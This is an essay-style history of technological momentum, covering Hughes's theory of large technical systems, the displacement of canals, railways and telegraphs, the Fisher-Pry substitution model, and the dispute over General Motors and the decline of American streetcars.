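# Mature technical systems that lost momentum or were dismantled

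## What technological momentum is and how a system can lose it

Technological momentum is the tendency of a mature technical system to keep growing in the same direction because people have invested money and careers in it and shaped laws and daily habits around it. The American historian Thomas Hughes introduced the idea in 1969, and historians have applied it to electric utilities, railways, car production and nuclear weapons programmes. Systems with momentum are hard to stop, yet some have stopped or changed course. Most American cities gave up their streetcars, US orders for new nuclear reactors stopped in the 1970s, a court settlement broke up the Bell telephone monopoly, and governments phased out leaded gasoline.

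### Large technical systems

A large technical system is a network of equipment, firms, laws, skills and users that together deliver a service. The usual example is an electricity grid, which includes power plants and cables, the banks that finance them, the agencies that regulate prices, the universities that train engineers and the households that buy the power.

Scholars have never agreed on a strict definition of large technical systems, so Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, list the systems' attributes instead. These systems combine social and technical parts, cover large areas, cost a great deal, coordinate their parts to perform a task, and differ in design from place to place. Mature systems also resist change, a trait the three call obduracy and Hughes calls momentum.

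In *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electrification between 1880 and 1930, Hughes described systems as passing through five phases: invention, technology transfer, growth, momentum and style. The phases overlap and do not always come in that order.

### One utility through the phases

Chicago's electric company went through all of these stages, though the first, invention, happened elsewhere. Thomas Edison devised a lighting system that included both lamps and generators, and for some time its weak point was a lamp filament that did not last. Hughes called a lagging part like this a reverse salient, after the stretches of a military front that fall behind the rest. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview, he explained that nobody could develop the rest of the system until inventors fixed the filament.

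Technology transfer carries a system to a new place. In Chicago, the Western Edison Light Company held the rights to sell Edison's lights from 1882. It became Chicago Edison in 1887 and elected Samuel Insull, who had worked for Edison, as its president in 1892, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Commonwealth Edison Company*.

Insull's new company ran one of about 20 power stations in a city of a million. Together the stations served 5,000 customers, according to PBS. He borrowed $250,000 and bought out his competitors. His main difficulty was that nobody could store electricity, so a company had to own enough generators for the busiest hour and pay for them during all the others. Engineers measure how fully a system is used by its load factor, the average share of its capacity in use. A station that can produce 10 megawatts and delivers 3 on average has a load factor of 30 percent.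 If the owner raises it to 60 percent, each unit of electricity has to cover only half as much of the cost of the building and machines.

Insull therefore went after customers who would keep his generators busy, above all the street railways. They could not raise money for power stations because city politics had complicated their franchises. A PBS programme on his career describes how he contracted to supply them and used the contracts to finance a large new station at Fisk Street. He installed the world's first modern turbogenerator there in 1902, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. The added load lowered the cost of each unit of electricity, which let him cut rates and attract still more load.

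By about this time the company had a near-monopoly and was gathering momentum. A merger in 1907 created Commonwealth Edison, and in 1913 Illinois set up a state utility commission, which Insull had sought because it would steady his relations with government. Similar bargains spread across the country. Hirsh (2013), in *Fifteen Years Later*, calls the result the "utility consensus". Managers, politicians, investors, engineers, educators and customers all expected to gain from regulated monopolies that built ever larger plants and sold ever cheaper power.

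Style, the last phase, covers the features a system takes from its surroundings. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares Chicago with London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one system with a few large turbine stations, a high load factor and low costs. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, running at 10 different frequencies. British engineers were as good as American ones. The systems differed because Parliament, from 1882, passed laws that kept electricity supply inside the boundaries of parishes and other old local governments so that those governments could regulate it.

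### What gives a system momentum

Hughes borrowed the word from physics and took the comparison fairly literally. A system's mass is its machines and structures, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is its goals. He then added people and institutions, which fit the analogy less neatly. Drawing on his lists and those of later writers, the main ingredients are:

- Sunk capital. Dams, power stations and special-purpose machines cost a great deal and are of little use for anything else, so their owners want to keep them running.
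- Trained people, whose skills and careers fit this system and may not fit another.
- Suppliers and lenders. Factories tool up to make the specialised parts, and banks tie their fortunes to the equipment, as described in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of his 1983 book.
- Regulators, professional societies and engineering schools, which grow up around the system and come to share its assumptions.
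- Dependent users, such as households in suburbs that nobody can reach without a car.

Hughes first worked out the idea of technological momentum from a case in German chemistry, which Shields (2007) retells in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*. During the First World War, the chemical firm BASF built up a staff of chemists and engineers around the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from the nitrogen in air. When the war ended, they looked for another problem that suited their skills and chose hydrogenation, a way of turning coal into gasoline. Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, built a hydrogenation plant at Leuna in 1926. The plant was making 70,000 tons of gasoline a year by late 1929 and 100,000 by 1931, but by then the Depression had ruined the market. In December 1933, Farben signed a contract to supply synthetic gasoline to Hitler's government.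 Hughes thought the firm did so mainly to save Leuna.

The story shows how an expensive plant and the people who run it can narrow a company's choices. It does not separate that pressure from the ordinary wish for profit, or from the politics of Farben's officials, some of whom may well have collaborated willingly, as Hughes allowed. Shields also points out that Hughes applied momentum to a full historical narrative only twice, for hydrogenation and for electric power. His other examples are sketches, and he offered no way to measure momentum. Shields instead suggests a "momentum profile", which records a system's momentum compared with similar systems and with its own past, its goals, and the forces speeding it up or slowing it down. Such a profile supports comparisons but cannot show how much force it would take to stop a given system.

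### Between determinism and social construction

Hughes placed momentum between two rival accounts of technology. Technological determinism holds that machines are the ultimate cause of social change, as in the prediction that computers will remake work. Social construction holds that society shapes technology, and its best-known example is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, touring cyclists, women, and elderly men each wanted something different. Manufacturers offered different machines, and the relative power of these groups decided which design survived.

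Hughes thought each account fitted a different stage in a system's life. In 1994 he used the example of EBASCO, an American company that owned electric utilities in the 1920s. At first society shaped EBASCO more than EBASCO shaped society, but the influence increasingly ran the other way as the system gained momentum. Hughes insisted that even then a system does not run itself. In his interview with American Heritage he argued both sides, describing how British towns held off large power networks for years to protect their local governments, but also saying that "there are few radical shifts and swerves in technology".

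This middle position is easier to defend than either of its rivals, partly because it allows for influence in either direction and so is harder to disprove. But Hughes's theory does make a testable prediction, that an old system with a lot of momentum should give way only to something very big.

### What can break momentum

Sovacool and colleagues summarise Hughes as holding that it takes a massive contingency to disrupt a system's momentum. In *Networks of Power* that contingency was war, and for EBASCO it was the Great Depression. The examples Hughes gave elsewhere were often smaller. In *American Genesis* (1989) he wrote that gasoline shortages had altered the design of cars, that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had set back the nuclear industry, and that the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger had sidetracked crewed spaceflight. In 1994 he added that carmakers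 had been forced to respond to demands for better mileage and less pollution, and he ended that essay by saying that momentum "is not irresistible".

The demands on carmakers differ from the other items, such as a war or a reactor accident, because voters and legislators can deliberately press for cleaner cars. A lever is a force that someone can apply deliberately to slow, redirect or end a system.

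Richard Hirsh, a historian of American electricity, argued in *Power Loss* (1999) that social and regulatory movements can alter momentum significantly when they coincide with technical change. His case is the American utilities, whose history he recounts in a later essay. By the late 1960s, the generating technology that had kept making electricity cheaper had stopped improving. Hirsh calls this technological stasis and traces it to the habits of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers as well as to the hardware. Fuel prices then jumped in 1973. Better plants had once let utilities offset rising costs, but now the companies had to raise their rates. Customers used less, and total consumption fell in 1974 and again in 1982. State regulators, who had routinely approved new power stations, began asking for energy efficiency instead. In 1978 Congress passed a law that encouraged independent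 companies to generate power, and some of them could do so about as cheaply as the monopolies.

Here Insull's loop ran in reverse, as higher prices reduced demand. The fuel shock came from outside the system, as Hughes would expect, but it did so much damage because the system had already weakened from within. Regulators acted only after both the weakening and the shock. Hirsh's evidence comes from a single industry, which survived, and consumption still grew by about 2 percent a year from 1973 to 2012. In terms of the momentum analogy, the utilities lost speed and some of their direction but kept nearly all their mass.

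### What happens after maturity

Hughes's phases end with momentum and style, so none of them describes a system in the condition of the utilities after 1973. Sovacool and colleagues add three more phases, which can also overlap.

The system adapts in reconfiguration, and the people who control it mostly stay in control. Operators may link with neighbouring networks, or use their larger reach to concentrate on profitable customers and drop poor or rural ones, as British utilities did.

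In contestation, someone challenges that control. The challenge can build slowly, which the three authors call drift. South Africa's state electricity monopoly, Eskom, has faced independent wind and solar producers since 2008. A government programme begun in 2011 bought more than 5,000 megawatts from 77 such projects, and Eskom resisted by delaying the contracts. Contestation can also come as a crisis. A broken rail caused the fatal Hatfield train crash in Britain on 17 October 2000. By the end of November, inspectors had found about 3,400 sites with cracked rails, and the government and industry went on to restructure the whole railway. A contested system may begin to decline, or it may recover as its managers adopt parts of what threatens it.

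Stagnation and decline come last. The three authors measure them by an actual loss of service, in quality or volume, or by a shrinking of the territory served. British coal meets the volume criterion, with production falling from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015. French railways lost passengers and closed lines. They also declined relative to roads. The railways' share of land freight fell from above 70 percent in the 1920s to below 40 percent by the 1970s, while roads came to carry more than half.

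These measures are more useful than the phases, which the paper illustrates with cases but does not test against a wider sample. Its description of decline is also a problem, because it is based partly on loss of control over a system, and service can grow after control is lost. For example, a telephone network may carry more calls after a court splits up the monopoly that ran it. Since "decline" does not distinguish loss of control from loss of service, four narrower terms are helpful.

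Displacement means that a system loses its users to a rival technology that serves the same need, as when French freight moved from rail to road. Stagnation means that a system stops growing but keeps running. Dismantling means that a system's equipment is removed or its service ends, planned or not. Reconfiguration means that the service continues while its ownership, rules, boundaries or components change. One system can go through several of these, and the order varies.

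### Whether momentum is reversible

Some writers doubt that a mature system can be turned back. In *Momentum*, a short essay written with China's development in mind, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes that large systems tend to continue in the same direction indefinitely, and that after a choice among technologies "there is no way to go back to the rejected alternatives". His example is the private car in the United States. It led to distant suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, and the dense cities that buses and trolleys once served well no longer exist.

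Feenberg's example is a good argument that Americans could not easily return to the trolley. But the trolley networks were large technical systems too, with tracks, power supplies, trained crews and daily riders, and they ended. The argument is therefore about whether a society can recover what it gave up, not whether a mature system can end. The abandoned streetcar lines and the broken-up telephone monopoly show that mature systems can end, and a single case would be enough to show it. These cases are much weaker evidence of how often mature systems end, since historians picked most of them because the system did end or change. The failed attempts to break up IBM and Microsoft are a partial check on that bias.

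## Canals, railways and telegraphs overtaken by rivals, 1830s to 2006

The most familiar explanation for the end of a mature system is that a rival displaced it, which can happen without anyone passing a law or winning a lawsuit. *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (Grübler, 1990) gave this explanation a detailed statistical treatment, following canals, railways, roads and air routes in several countries over about 200 years, and described their history as a regular sequence of replacements. If that is the usual pattern, the momentum Hughes described lasts until something better comes along and then gives way on a fairly predictable schedule.

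### Canals

Americans built more than 4,000 miles of canals between 1815 and 1860 at a cost of nearly $200 million, according to *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (Cranmer, 1960). State governments put up much of the money. By 1838 the states owed $175 million, including $60 million for canals and $42 million for the railways that competed with them.

The American canal network reached its greatest length, about 6,860 km, in 1861. The railways had overtaken the canals in length in the 1840s, and their freight traffic tripled from 1.1 billion ton-miles in 1852 to 3.3 billion in 1860, according to Cain's *Railroad receipts and freight traffic*. Trains were faster and reached more places. They took passengers and mail from the canals first, then manufactured goods, and later coal and other bulk freight. By the end of the century more than 4,000 km of canal had closed.

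The Erie Canal in New York held out much longer. When a railway opened in 1836 along 78 miles of the canal's route, the state legislature forbade the railway to carry freight. Consider the Source New York's *Erie Canal Freight* records that the legislature had dropped such restrictions by the 1850s and that the state stopped charging canal tolls in 1882. The Erie carried its highest annual tonnage in 1880, almost 30 years after through railways began competing with it, according to Consider the Source New York's *Railroads and New York's Canals*. It had lost its passengers but still competed for bulk freight. Most of the smaller branch canals, which the state had never enlarged to match the enlarged Erie, did not survive.

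England's canal network had nearly stopped growing before the railways could hurt it. Over 90 percent of its eventual length was in place by 1830, and Grübler calculates that an observer could have predicted the end of growth as early as 1800. Railways turned this stagnation into decline. Railway companies controlled a third of English canal mileage by 1870 and more than half by 1883. They closed some canals and laid track in the beds. Parliament passed four acts between 1858 and 1888 to control the process, with little effect.

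### Railways

The railways then lost users too. The American network peaked at about 300,000 miles in 1929, and its owners had closed some 124,000 miles by 1986. Private cars accounted for nearly 90 percent of intercity passenger travel in the 1960s, before airlines began to take travellers from them. From about 1970, trains accounted for less than 1 percent. Streetcars also lost riders to cars and buses, though historians dispute how much of that loss was deliberate.

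Replacement was slower and messier in French freight. The railways gained freight as dramatically as they later lost it to the roads. Inland waterways peaked in 1847 at 38 percent of all ton-kilometres (one ton carried one kilometre). Railways rose from 1 percent to nearly 50 percent in less than 20 years and peaked at 79 percent in 1926. Trucks took about a quarter of the market between 1910 and the late 1930s, at first mostly from horses. Oil pipelines, which hardly existed before 1950, reached about 15 percent in the 1970s and then declined.

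A system can lose most of its market share while keeping or even increasing its traffic. French railways carried more freight after the 1920s than before, but their share fell because the whole market grew faster. The horse was the only means of moving goods used in France since 1800 that had disappeared by the 1980s.

### The telegraph

The electric telegraph had itself displaced an earlier visual system. In 1791 the Frenchman Claude Chappe sent a message ten miles using a telescope, a clock, a codebook, and black and white panels. By 1799 his towers stood across France, with mechanical arms whose positions operators looked up in a codebook of more than 8,000 entries. The electric telegraph could not compete with this network at first, because inventors had yet to perfect ways of sending and recording the signal (Nonnenmacher, *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*). The first electric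 lines opened in Britain in 1837 and the United States in 1844. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994) connects the French case to a wider pattern in which a technique changes little for decades until a breakthrough overturns it, sometimes with little warning.

The electric telegraph declined gradually. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and offered the patent to Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, for $100,000, but the company turned it down. In 1879 the two sides signed a contract that split the business into separate telegraph and telephone markets. Historians usually treat this contract as the start of Western Union's decline, according to *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011).

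American telegraph traffic did not peak until 1945, almost 70 years after Bell's patent. Western Union alone handled 63 million messages in 1900, and all American telegraph companies handled 212 million in 1930 and a record 236 million in 1945. The telephone was a local service at first, and local calls made up 97 percent of telephone business in 1900. Long-distance calls were also expensive. In 1919 a three-minute daytime call from New York to Chicago cost $4.65, while a ten-word telegram cost 60 cents. Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Western Union* adds that many people still had no telephone and that a telegram left a permanent record.

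By 1960 a telephone call and a telegram each cost $1.45, and by 1970 a call cost less than half as much as a telegram. But the number of telegrams fell by nearly half between 1945 and 1960, when calls still cost more than telegrams or had only just matched them in price, so price alone does not explain the switch. Callers could also get an immediate answer, and businesses could by then install teletype machines to send and receive messages on their own premises.

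The overland telegraph industry in rich countries was dead or dying by 1970, according to Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Telegraph* (2026), though undersea cables lasted longer. Western Union ended its telegram service on 27 January 2006 and laid off the last 30 workers who ran it. Traffic had fallen from 200 million telegrams in 1929 to 20,000 in 2005, according to the company's spokesman in Computerwoche's *Technology victim Western Union ends telegrams*. The company was still thriving. Its financial services had brought in $4 billion the year before, according to VOA News' *The Western Union Telegram Is No More*.

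### The substitution model

The standard mathematical description of such replacements comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They made three assumptions:

- The old and new technologies compete for the same market.
- Once the new one has taken a few percent of the market, it goes on to take all of it.
- The new technology's share grows, in proportional terms, at a rate that depends on how much of the market is left to win.

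Call the rival's market share f and write the third assumption as an equation. The growth of f per year, divided by f, equals a(1 − f), where a is a constant that sets the speed. The solution is

ln(f / (1 − f)) = a(t − t₀)

where t is the year and t₀ is the year in which the rival reaches half the market. The quantity f / (1 − f) is the rival's share divided by the old system's share. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, so an analyst can plot a few years of data, draw the line and read off the future. The share itself follows an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and steepest in the middle.

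Suppose a is 0.08 per year. At a 10 percent share, f / (1 − f) is 1/9, and its logarithm is about −2.2. At 50 percent the logarithm is zero, so the rise from 10 to 50 percent takes 2.2 / 0.08, or about 27 years. The curve is symmetrical, so reaching 90 percent takes about as long again, for a total of about 55 years. Going from 1 to 10 percent takes 30 years, during which the old system's owners might reasonably think that the rival was a niche product.

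Steamships replaced sailing ships at almost exactly this speed. In Grübler's fit, steam reached half of the world's merchant tonnage in 1894 and 90 percent in 1921, and its rise from 10 to 90 percent took 55 years.

Fisher and Pry fitted their curve to 17 replacements, including synthetic fibres for natural ones and new steelmaking processes for old, and it matched them closely. The equation describes the course of a replacement but does not explain its causes. The constant a, estimated from the data, combines the effects of price, speed, convenience, law and anything else that affects users' choices.

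### How well the curves fit

Grübler used the same family of curves for the growth of networks, measuring each network against its final length instead of the whole market. American canals took about 30 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of their final length, railways 55 and surfaced roads 65. Their periods of fastest growth came about 55 years apart. He also compared the networks by their share of total US route length. On the same 10-to-90 measure, railways took about 45 years to replace canals, and roads took about 80 to replace railways.

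Grübler reports that nearly all his curves had an R² well above 0.9, and most above 0.99. R² measures how much of the variation a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. These values are weaker evidence than they look, because a network's length usually rises smoothly for decades and many S-shaped curves will pass close to such data. He also tried several models and published the best fits.

In his own test on British railways, he used data from 1855 to 1912 to calculate the final length each model implied. The ordinary S-curve gave about 32,900 km with an R² of 0.994, and the network peaked at 32,850 km. A lopsided version of the curve had a slightly higher R², 0.996, but gave 41,700 km, which was 27 percent too high. He warns that R² values from different methods are only roughly comparable, but the test still showed that a good fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast.

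French freight did not fit the time-based substitution model at all. Each new mode gained market share quickly at first and then more slowly, and rail's share barely changed from 1880 to 1930. Grübler argued that travellers choose mostly by speed, while shippers of gravel or coal also care a great deal about cost. He thought that a proper freight model would need to use price and performance instead of time.

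### Subsidies and policy behind the curves

Grübler found that roads gained on railways in both the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their opposite economic systems, with the Soviet Union about 30 years behind. He inferred that the causes were more fundamental than prices or politics, and lay mainly in people's wish to go further in the hour or so a day they are willing to spend travelling. In France, road transport gained on rail at the same speed before and after the Second World War, so he argued that post-war policy had not caused the railways' decline.

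But countries with similar curves made very different decisions. The Soviet government doubled its railway network between 1918 and 1986, to 145,600 km, while American companies were closing theirs. Railways lost share in both countries because the comparison also counts the length of roads and air routes, and air routes add length without any construction along the way. Austria kept its network at about 6,000 km from 1919 onwards, and Grübler reports that people often attribute this to the political influence of the railway union. European railways also gave large discounts to students, soldiers and the elderly, which helped keep trains running on routes that might otherwise have closed. The steady speed found in France could also be the result of steady policy, if governments favoured roads both before and after the war.

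### What survives

Old systems can also improve in response to new rivals, which historians of technology call the sailing ship effect. After steamships appeared, sailing ships improved so much that the clipper age began, and their total tonnage kept rising for a time. They stayed in business for about 100 years after steam arrived by moving to cargoes for which speed mattered less, including coal for the steamships.

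Grübler accepts that the improvements to sailing ships were real but found no trace of them in the smooth worldwide curve of steam replacing sail. This does not settle how much the improvements mattered, because nobody can observe how fast steam would have replaced sailing ships that had stopped improving.

Physical networks last even longer than their market share does. The table gives Grübler's figures for the lengths of several networks at or near their peak and afterwards.

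| Network | Peak or starting length | Later length |
|---|---|---|
| US canals | 6,860 km (1861) | under 2,900 km (about 1900) |
| US railways | about 483,000 km (1929) | about 288,000 km (1986) |
| British railways | 32,850 km (1928) | 16,670 km (1986) |
| French railways | 42,600 km (1933) | 34,640 km (1986) |
| Austrian railways | about 6,000 km (1919) | about 6,000 km (mid-1980s) |
| Soviet railways | 71,000 km (1918) | 145,600 km (1986) |

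The world's total railway length hardly changed from the 1930s to the 1980s, but the traffic did. In England and Wales, low-value goods such as minerals brought in 34 percent of railway freight income in 1856 and at least 65 percent in the 1970s and 1980s. The railways had come to depend on the kind of cargo once left to the canals. Grübler concluded that old infrastructures are "here to last", though they become less important and are often put to new uses, as when holidaymakers took over the canals.

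In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argued that historians pay too much attention to when people invented things and too little to what people use, and that many supposedly obsolete technologies remained important long after their replacements appeared. One of his examples is the German army's reliance on horses in the Second World War. His argument implies that a historian who dates a system's end from the arrival of its rival will place that end decades too early.

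### Whether displacement is the usual ending

Rivals ended the telegram and most American canals, but these three replacements do not show that mature systems usually end this way. Fisher and Pry's substitution model cannot show it either, because it assumes that a replacement runs to completion once it is under way. Their 17 cases were all technologies that had caught on, so they would not have included a rival that took 5 percent of a market and then failed.

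To justify the word "usual", a researcher would have to start from the systems rather than their replacements. For example, they could list every national canal, railway, telegraph, gas and electricity network that was mature in 1900, including those that simply carried on. They would then record which had lost most of their users by 2000, which had closed, and whether a rival, a government or a financial collapse came first. Neither Fisher and Pry nor Grübler did this, and there seems to be no such count elsewhere. Even with such a count, the answer would depend on how an ending is defined. French railways lost most of the freight market between the 1920s and the 1970s, but the tonnage they carried had not declined.

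## American streetcars and the General Motors dispute, 1914 to 1960s

Streetcars look like another case of displacement, since buses and cars took their riders much as trains had taken passengers from the canals. But many Americans believe that General Motors deliberately eliminated streetcars, and in 1949 a federal jury convicted the company of a conspiracy in the city transit business. If the popular belief is right, a few companies with money to invest ended one of the country's largest technical systems, and momentum is easier to overcome than Hughes supposed.

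### The network at its peak

Electric streetcars spread quickly after 1888. By the First World War, few American towns of more than 10,000 people lacked a line, according to *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (Slater, 1997). Ridership peaked at 13.8 billion in 1920, about 130 rides for every American, and had dropped to 11.8 billion by 1929, before the Depression.

Small cities abandoned streetcars first, some as early as 1917. Of the cities with public transport, 10 percent had only buses in 1924, 20 percent in 1929 and 50 percent in 1937. By then just 39 cities relied on streetcars alone. In Burlington, Vermont, people celebrated the change in August 1929 by burning the last streetcar (pictured in Sovacool et al.). By 1944 buses carried more riders than streetcars nationwide, and by the late 1960s only a handful of cities still had a streetcar line. Companies and cities tore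 up almost 17,000 miles of track, according to Planetizen's *The Real Story Behind the Death of Streetcars in the United States*.

### The squeeze on the companies

The streetcar companies' trouble began with the franchise, a contract that let a company run cars in a city's streets, usually without competitors, in return for certain duties. Companies usually charged a nickel for any distance and needed official permission to raise the fare. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so a fare that had covered costs before the war no longer did.

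New Jersey's main operator, Public Service Railway, carried a record 362 million riders in 1920 and still lost money, as it had since 1918. Its workers wanted a 30 percent raise. In October 1921 the company asked to raise its fare from 7 cents to 10, and the regulators allowed 8. Slater thinks companies free to set their own prices would have charged by distance, perhaps 3 cents for a ride within the inner city and up to 10 cents to the suburbs. Such zone fares were common outside North America, but American riders and politicians insisted on the flat fare.

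The companies also had to pave the streets they ran on, a duty left over from when horses pulled the cars and wore down the road. Motorists and rival bus operators drove on the same pavement. In Los Angeles, a city board estimated in the 1920s that track upkeep, paving, power and depreciation used 4 cents of every 5-cent fare. That estimate looks too high, because it would have left one cent for everything else, including the crews' wages, which Slater calls the biggest cost in public transport.

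In the middle of 1914, drivers in Los Angeles began carrying passengers along the streetcar routes in ordinary cars for a nickel, or "jitney" in the slang of the time. The city had 800 jitneys by the end of the year, and the country had an estimated 62,000 licensed ones at the peak in 1915. They were faster than streetcars and came more often. Some streetcar companies lost as much as half their riders.

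The streetcar companies turned to local governments for protection, as New York's canal supporters had done against the railways. Cities required jitney drivers to buy liability bonds, which often cost a quarter to a half of their net earnings. Some places also set minimum working hours, kept jitneys away from busy areas or held them to 10 miles an hour. By the end of 1916 only 6,000 jitneys were left. The companies had won, but in most places they had also committed themselves to fighting the motor bus, which would soon improve greatly.

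New Jersey was an exception. Its legislature and courts let jitneys go on competing, and by 1922 the state had 27 percent of the nation's buses and 3 percent of its people. Jitney buses carried a third of the riders in Public Service Railway's territory in 1923. The company's president, Thomas McCarter, who had called them "this jitney evil", then bought out most of the operators, and in 1924 the company began replacing its smaller streetcar lines with buses. This suggests that regulation elsewhere had held buses back and delayed the streetcars' losses to them.

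Many streetcar companies were still insolvent after they defeated the jitneys. Bankrupt companies ran about half of the country's streetcar mileage by 1918, and New York's main Manhattan operator went into receivership in 1919. Wartime inflation did the most visible damage, but earlier mergers and overvalued stock had also weakened many companies.

Private cars then multiplied, from 8.1 million in 1920 to 23.1 million in 1929. Slater nevertheless blames buses for the streetcars' first losses, because the combined ridership of streetcars and buses kept rising until 1926. But by his own figures, annual streetcar ridership fell by 2 billion between 1920 and 1929 while bus ridership rose by about 2.6 billion, so the total rose by around 4 percent. Because the urban population grew by more than a quarter over the same decade, the average city resident was using public transport less, and the car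 is the most likely reason.

### Worn-out track

A streetcar company that owned good track had little reason to switch to buses, because it had already paid for the track and would have to write off the investment if it abandoned the line. When the rails or wires wore out, or the city ordered a street repaved, the company had to decide whether to spend money on the line again.

Suppose a streetcar costs 40 cents a mile to run and a bus costs 45. While the track is sound, the company keeps its streetcars. Once the track wears out, new track and paving would cost $50,000 a year in interest and depreciation. On a busy line, where the cars run a million miles a year, that adds 5 cents a mile, and streetcars and buses cost the same. On a quiet line with 200,000 miles a year, it adds 25 cents, and the bus is 20 cents a mile cheaper. This is why small cities and lightly used routes switched to buses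 first.

Running costs also moved in the bus's favour. *Fortune* reported in 1936 that a large bus cost about four-fifths as much to run as a trolley. By 1949 San Francisco was spending $4.50 an hour on a bus and $7.11 on a streetcar. These averages are an imperfect comparison, since buses and streetcars served different routes and carried different loads.

By 1935 most American streetcars were at least 25 years old, according to Bianco (1998), in *Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit*. The companies could choose among three replacements:

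- The motor bus, which cost between $1,000 and $10,000 and needed no track or wires.
- The trolleybus, an electric bus drawing power from overhead wires, at $9,000 to $14,000.
- The PCC car, a fast and comfortable new streetcar that came out of six years of joint research by the industry, at $14,000 to $15,000.

Companies deep in debt tended to buy whatever was cheapest that year, even where a streetcar would have lasted longer. Heavy traffic during the Second World War then wore out much of the remaining track.

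The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 removed some streetcar owners who might have kept their lines running. Electric utilities owned many streetcar lines, partly because the lines were good customers for power, as Insull had found in Chicago. In the early 1930s a General Motors subsidiary tried to persuade these owners to switch to buses and had little success. Congress passed the act after several utility empires collapsed, and it pushed utilities to sell businesses outside their core. Many sold their transit lines, which then lost the backing of a power company, and many of the new owners had to pay full price for electricity. Louis Guilbault, who believes in the conspiracy, points out that the law kept electrical companies out of transit but left oil, tire and car companies free to buy in.

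### National City Lines

The company at the centre of the dispute began in Minnesota in 1920 with two second-hand buses. Its founders, the Fitzgerald brothers, reorganised it in 1936 as National City Lines, a holding company that bought local transit systems. The fullest neutral account of what followed is *United States v. National City Lines* (1951), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit.

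In 1938 National wanted to buy systems in cities where, in the court's words, "street cars were no longer practicable", and to run buses there instead. It was short of capital and doubted that it could raise enough from the public, so it went to the firms that sold it buses, tires and fuel. General Motors, Firestone, Phillips Petroleum, Standard Oil of California and Mack Trucks all invested, some of them in National's sister company on the Pacific coast. Together they paid over $9 million for preferred stock, at more than the market price.

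In exchange, the City Lines companies signed ten-year contracts to buy their buses, tires and fuel only from these investors. They also agreed not to buy new equipment that used "any fuel or means of propulsion other than gas". The court thought the evidence showed that National had proposed the financing and the suppliers had proposed the exclusive contracts.

National controlled 29 local companies in 27 cities in April 1939. By April 1947 the group had 46 systems in 45 cities across 16 states, including Los Angeles, Baltimore, St. Louis and Oakland. The suppliers sold the group more than $37 million worth of goods between 1937 and May 1947.

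General Motors had done something similar earlier on a small scale. In 1932 its bus subsidiary put $300,000 into a holding company that bought transit systems in Kalamazoo and Saginaw, Michigan, and in Springfield, Ohio, replaced their streetcars with buses, and then sold them. The company later tried to persuade Portland, Oregon, to do the same, but the city refused.

### What the jury decided

On 9 April 1947 a federal grand jury in California indicted nine companies and seven of their officers and directors. The case moved to Chicago, where a trial jury reached a verdict on two charges in 1949.

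The jury acquitted the firms of conspiring to gain control of a substantial number of city transit companies and shut rival suppliers out of them, but convicted them of conspiring to monopolize the sale of buses, fuel, tires and tubes to the transit companies that City Lines controlled. The court fined General Motors $5,000 and its treasurer $1. The appeals court upheld the convictions in January 1951. It saw no contradiction in the verdicts, since firms can conspire to monopolize sales to a group of companies without conspiring to take over their industry.

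Neither charge accused anyone of destroying streetcars, so the often repeated claim that a court convicted General Motors of replacing electric transit with buses is false. Guy Span's *Paving the Way for Buses* is also wrong to treat the acquittal as a finding that there was no illegal conspiracy to destroy streetcars, because the jury never had to decide that question.

The contracts are better evidence for the conspiracy than the verdict is. They banned equipment that did not run on gasoline, though the parties later relaxed the ban to allow diesel. These terms ruled out new streetcars and trolleybuses, but the ban was weaker in practice. National's company in Los Angeles bought 40 new PCC streetcars in 1948, and its subsidiary in El Paso, Texas, was still running streetcars in 1960.

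A parallel civil case ended in 1955, and the judge ordered no further remedy against General Motors, according to Bianco. A civil judgment published by the Justice Department restricted contracts that tied a supplier's financing of National to purchases from that supplier, or that gave a supplier a say in converting from one type of vehicle to another.

### Snell's case and the replies

The story became famous in 1974, during the oil crisis, when the lawyer Bradford Snell presented his study *American Ground Transport* to a Senate antitrust subcommittee. Snell argued that General Motors and its allies had destroyed more than 100 electric rail systems in 45 cities. According to a sympathetic summary in CounterPunch (2008), he believed that carmakers had run out of new buyers by the mid-1920s. On his account, General Motors understood that people with good public transport would not buy cars,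 so it replaced streetcars with buses that passengers would dislike and eventually abandon for cars. The mayors of San Francisco and Los Angeles testified in his support.

The economist David St. Clair, who broadly agreed with Snell, saw that the theory depends on buses being worse than streetcars, because owners would have switched to better or cheaper buses without any plot. He concluded that buses were worse.

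George Hilton, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had co-written a history of interurban railways that Snell relied on, testified against him at the same hearings. He called parts of the study "so completely oversimplified that it is difficult to take seriously". Hilton argued that a change this large had to come from public preferences and new technology, and that no single company could have caused it. This is too strong as a general rule, since companies do sometimes speed up or block large changes, but Slater later supplied many of the details missing from his argument.

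Snell had described New York's conversion from streetcars to buses in 1936 as the turning point for the whole industry. Slater examined the 43 transit routes and found that streetcars stayed on seven of them until 1948. Sixteen had always been bus, jitney or horse-drawn omnibus routes. On another ten, the streetcar companies had failed or abandoned their lines before the General Motors affiliate arrived, or an unconnected company had taken over. The affiliate converted the remaining ten, and ridership on them rose 62 percent in the first year.

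Snell blamed General Motors for the loss of two Los Angeles systems, the Los Angeles Railway and the suburban Pacific Electric. National took over only the Los Angeles Railway, in the mid-1940s, and still ran some streetcars when it sold the system to a public authority in 1958. Pacific Electric, which the Southern Pacific Railroad owned until 1953, had been buying buses since the First World War. The public authority closed the last Pacific Electric line in 1961 and the last Los Angeles Railway lines in 1963.

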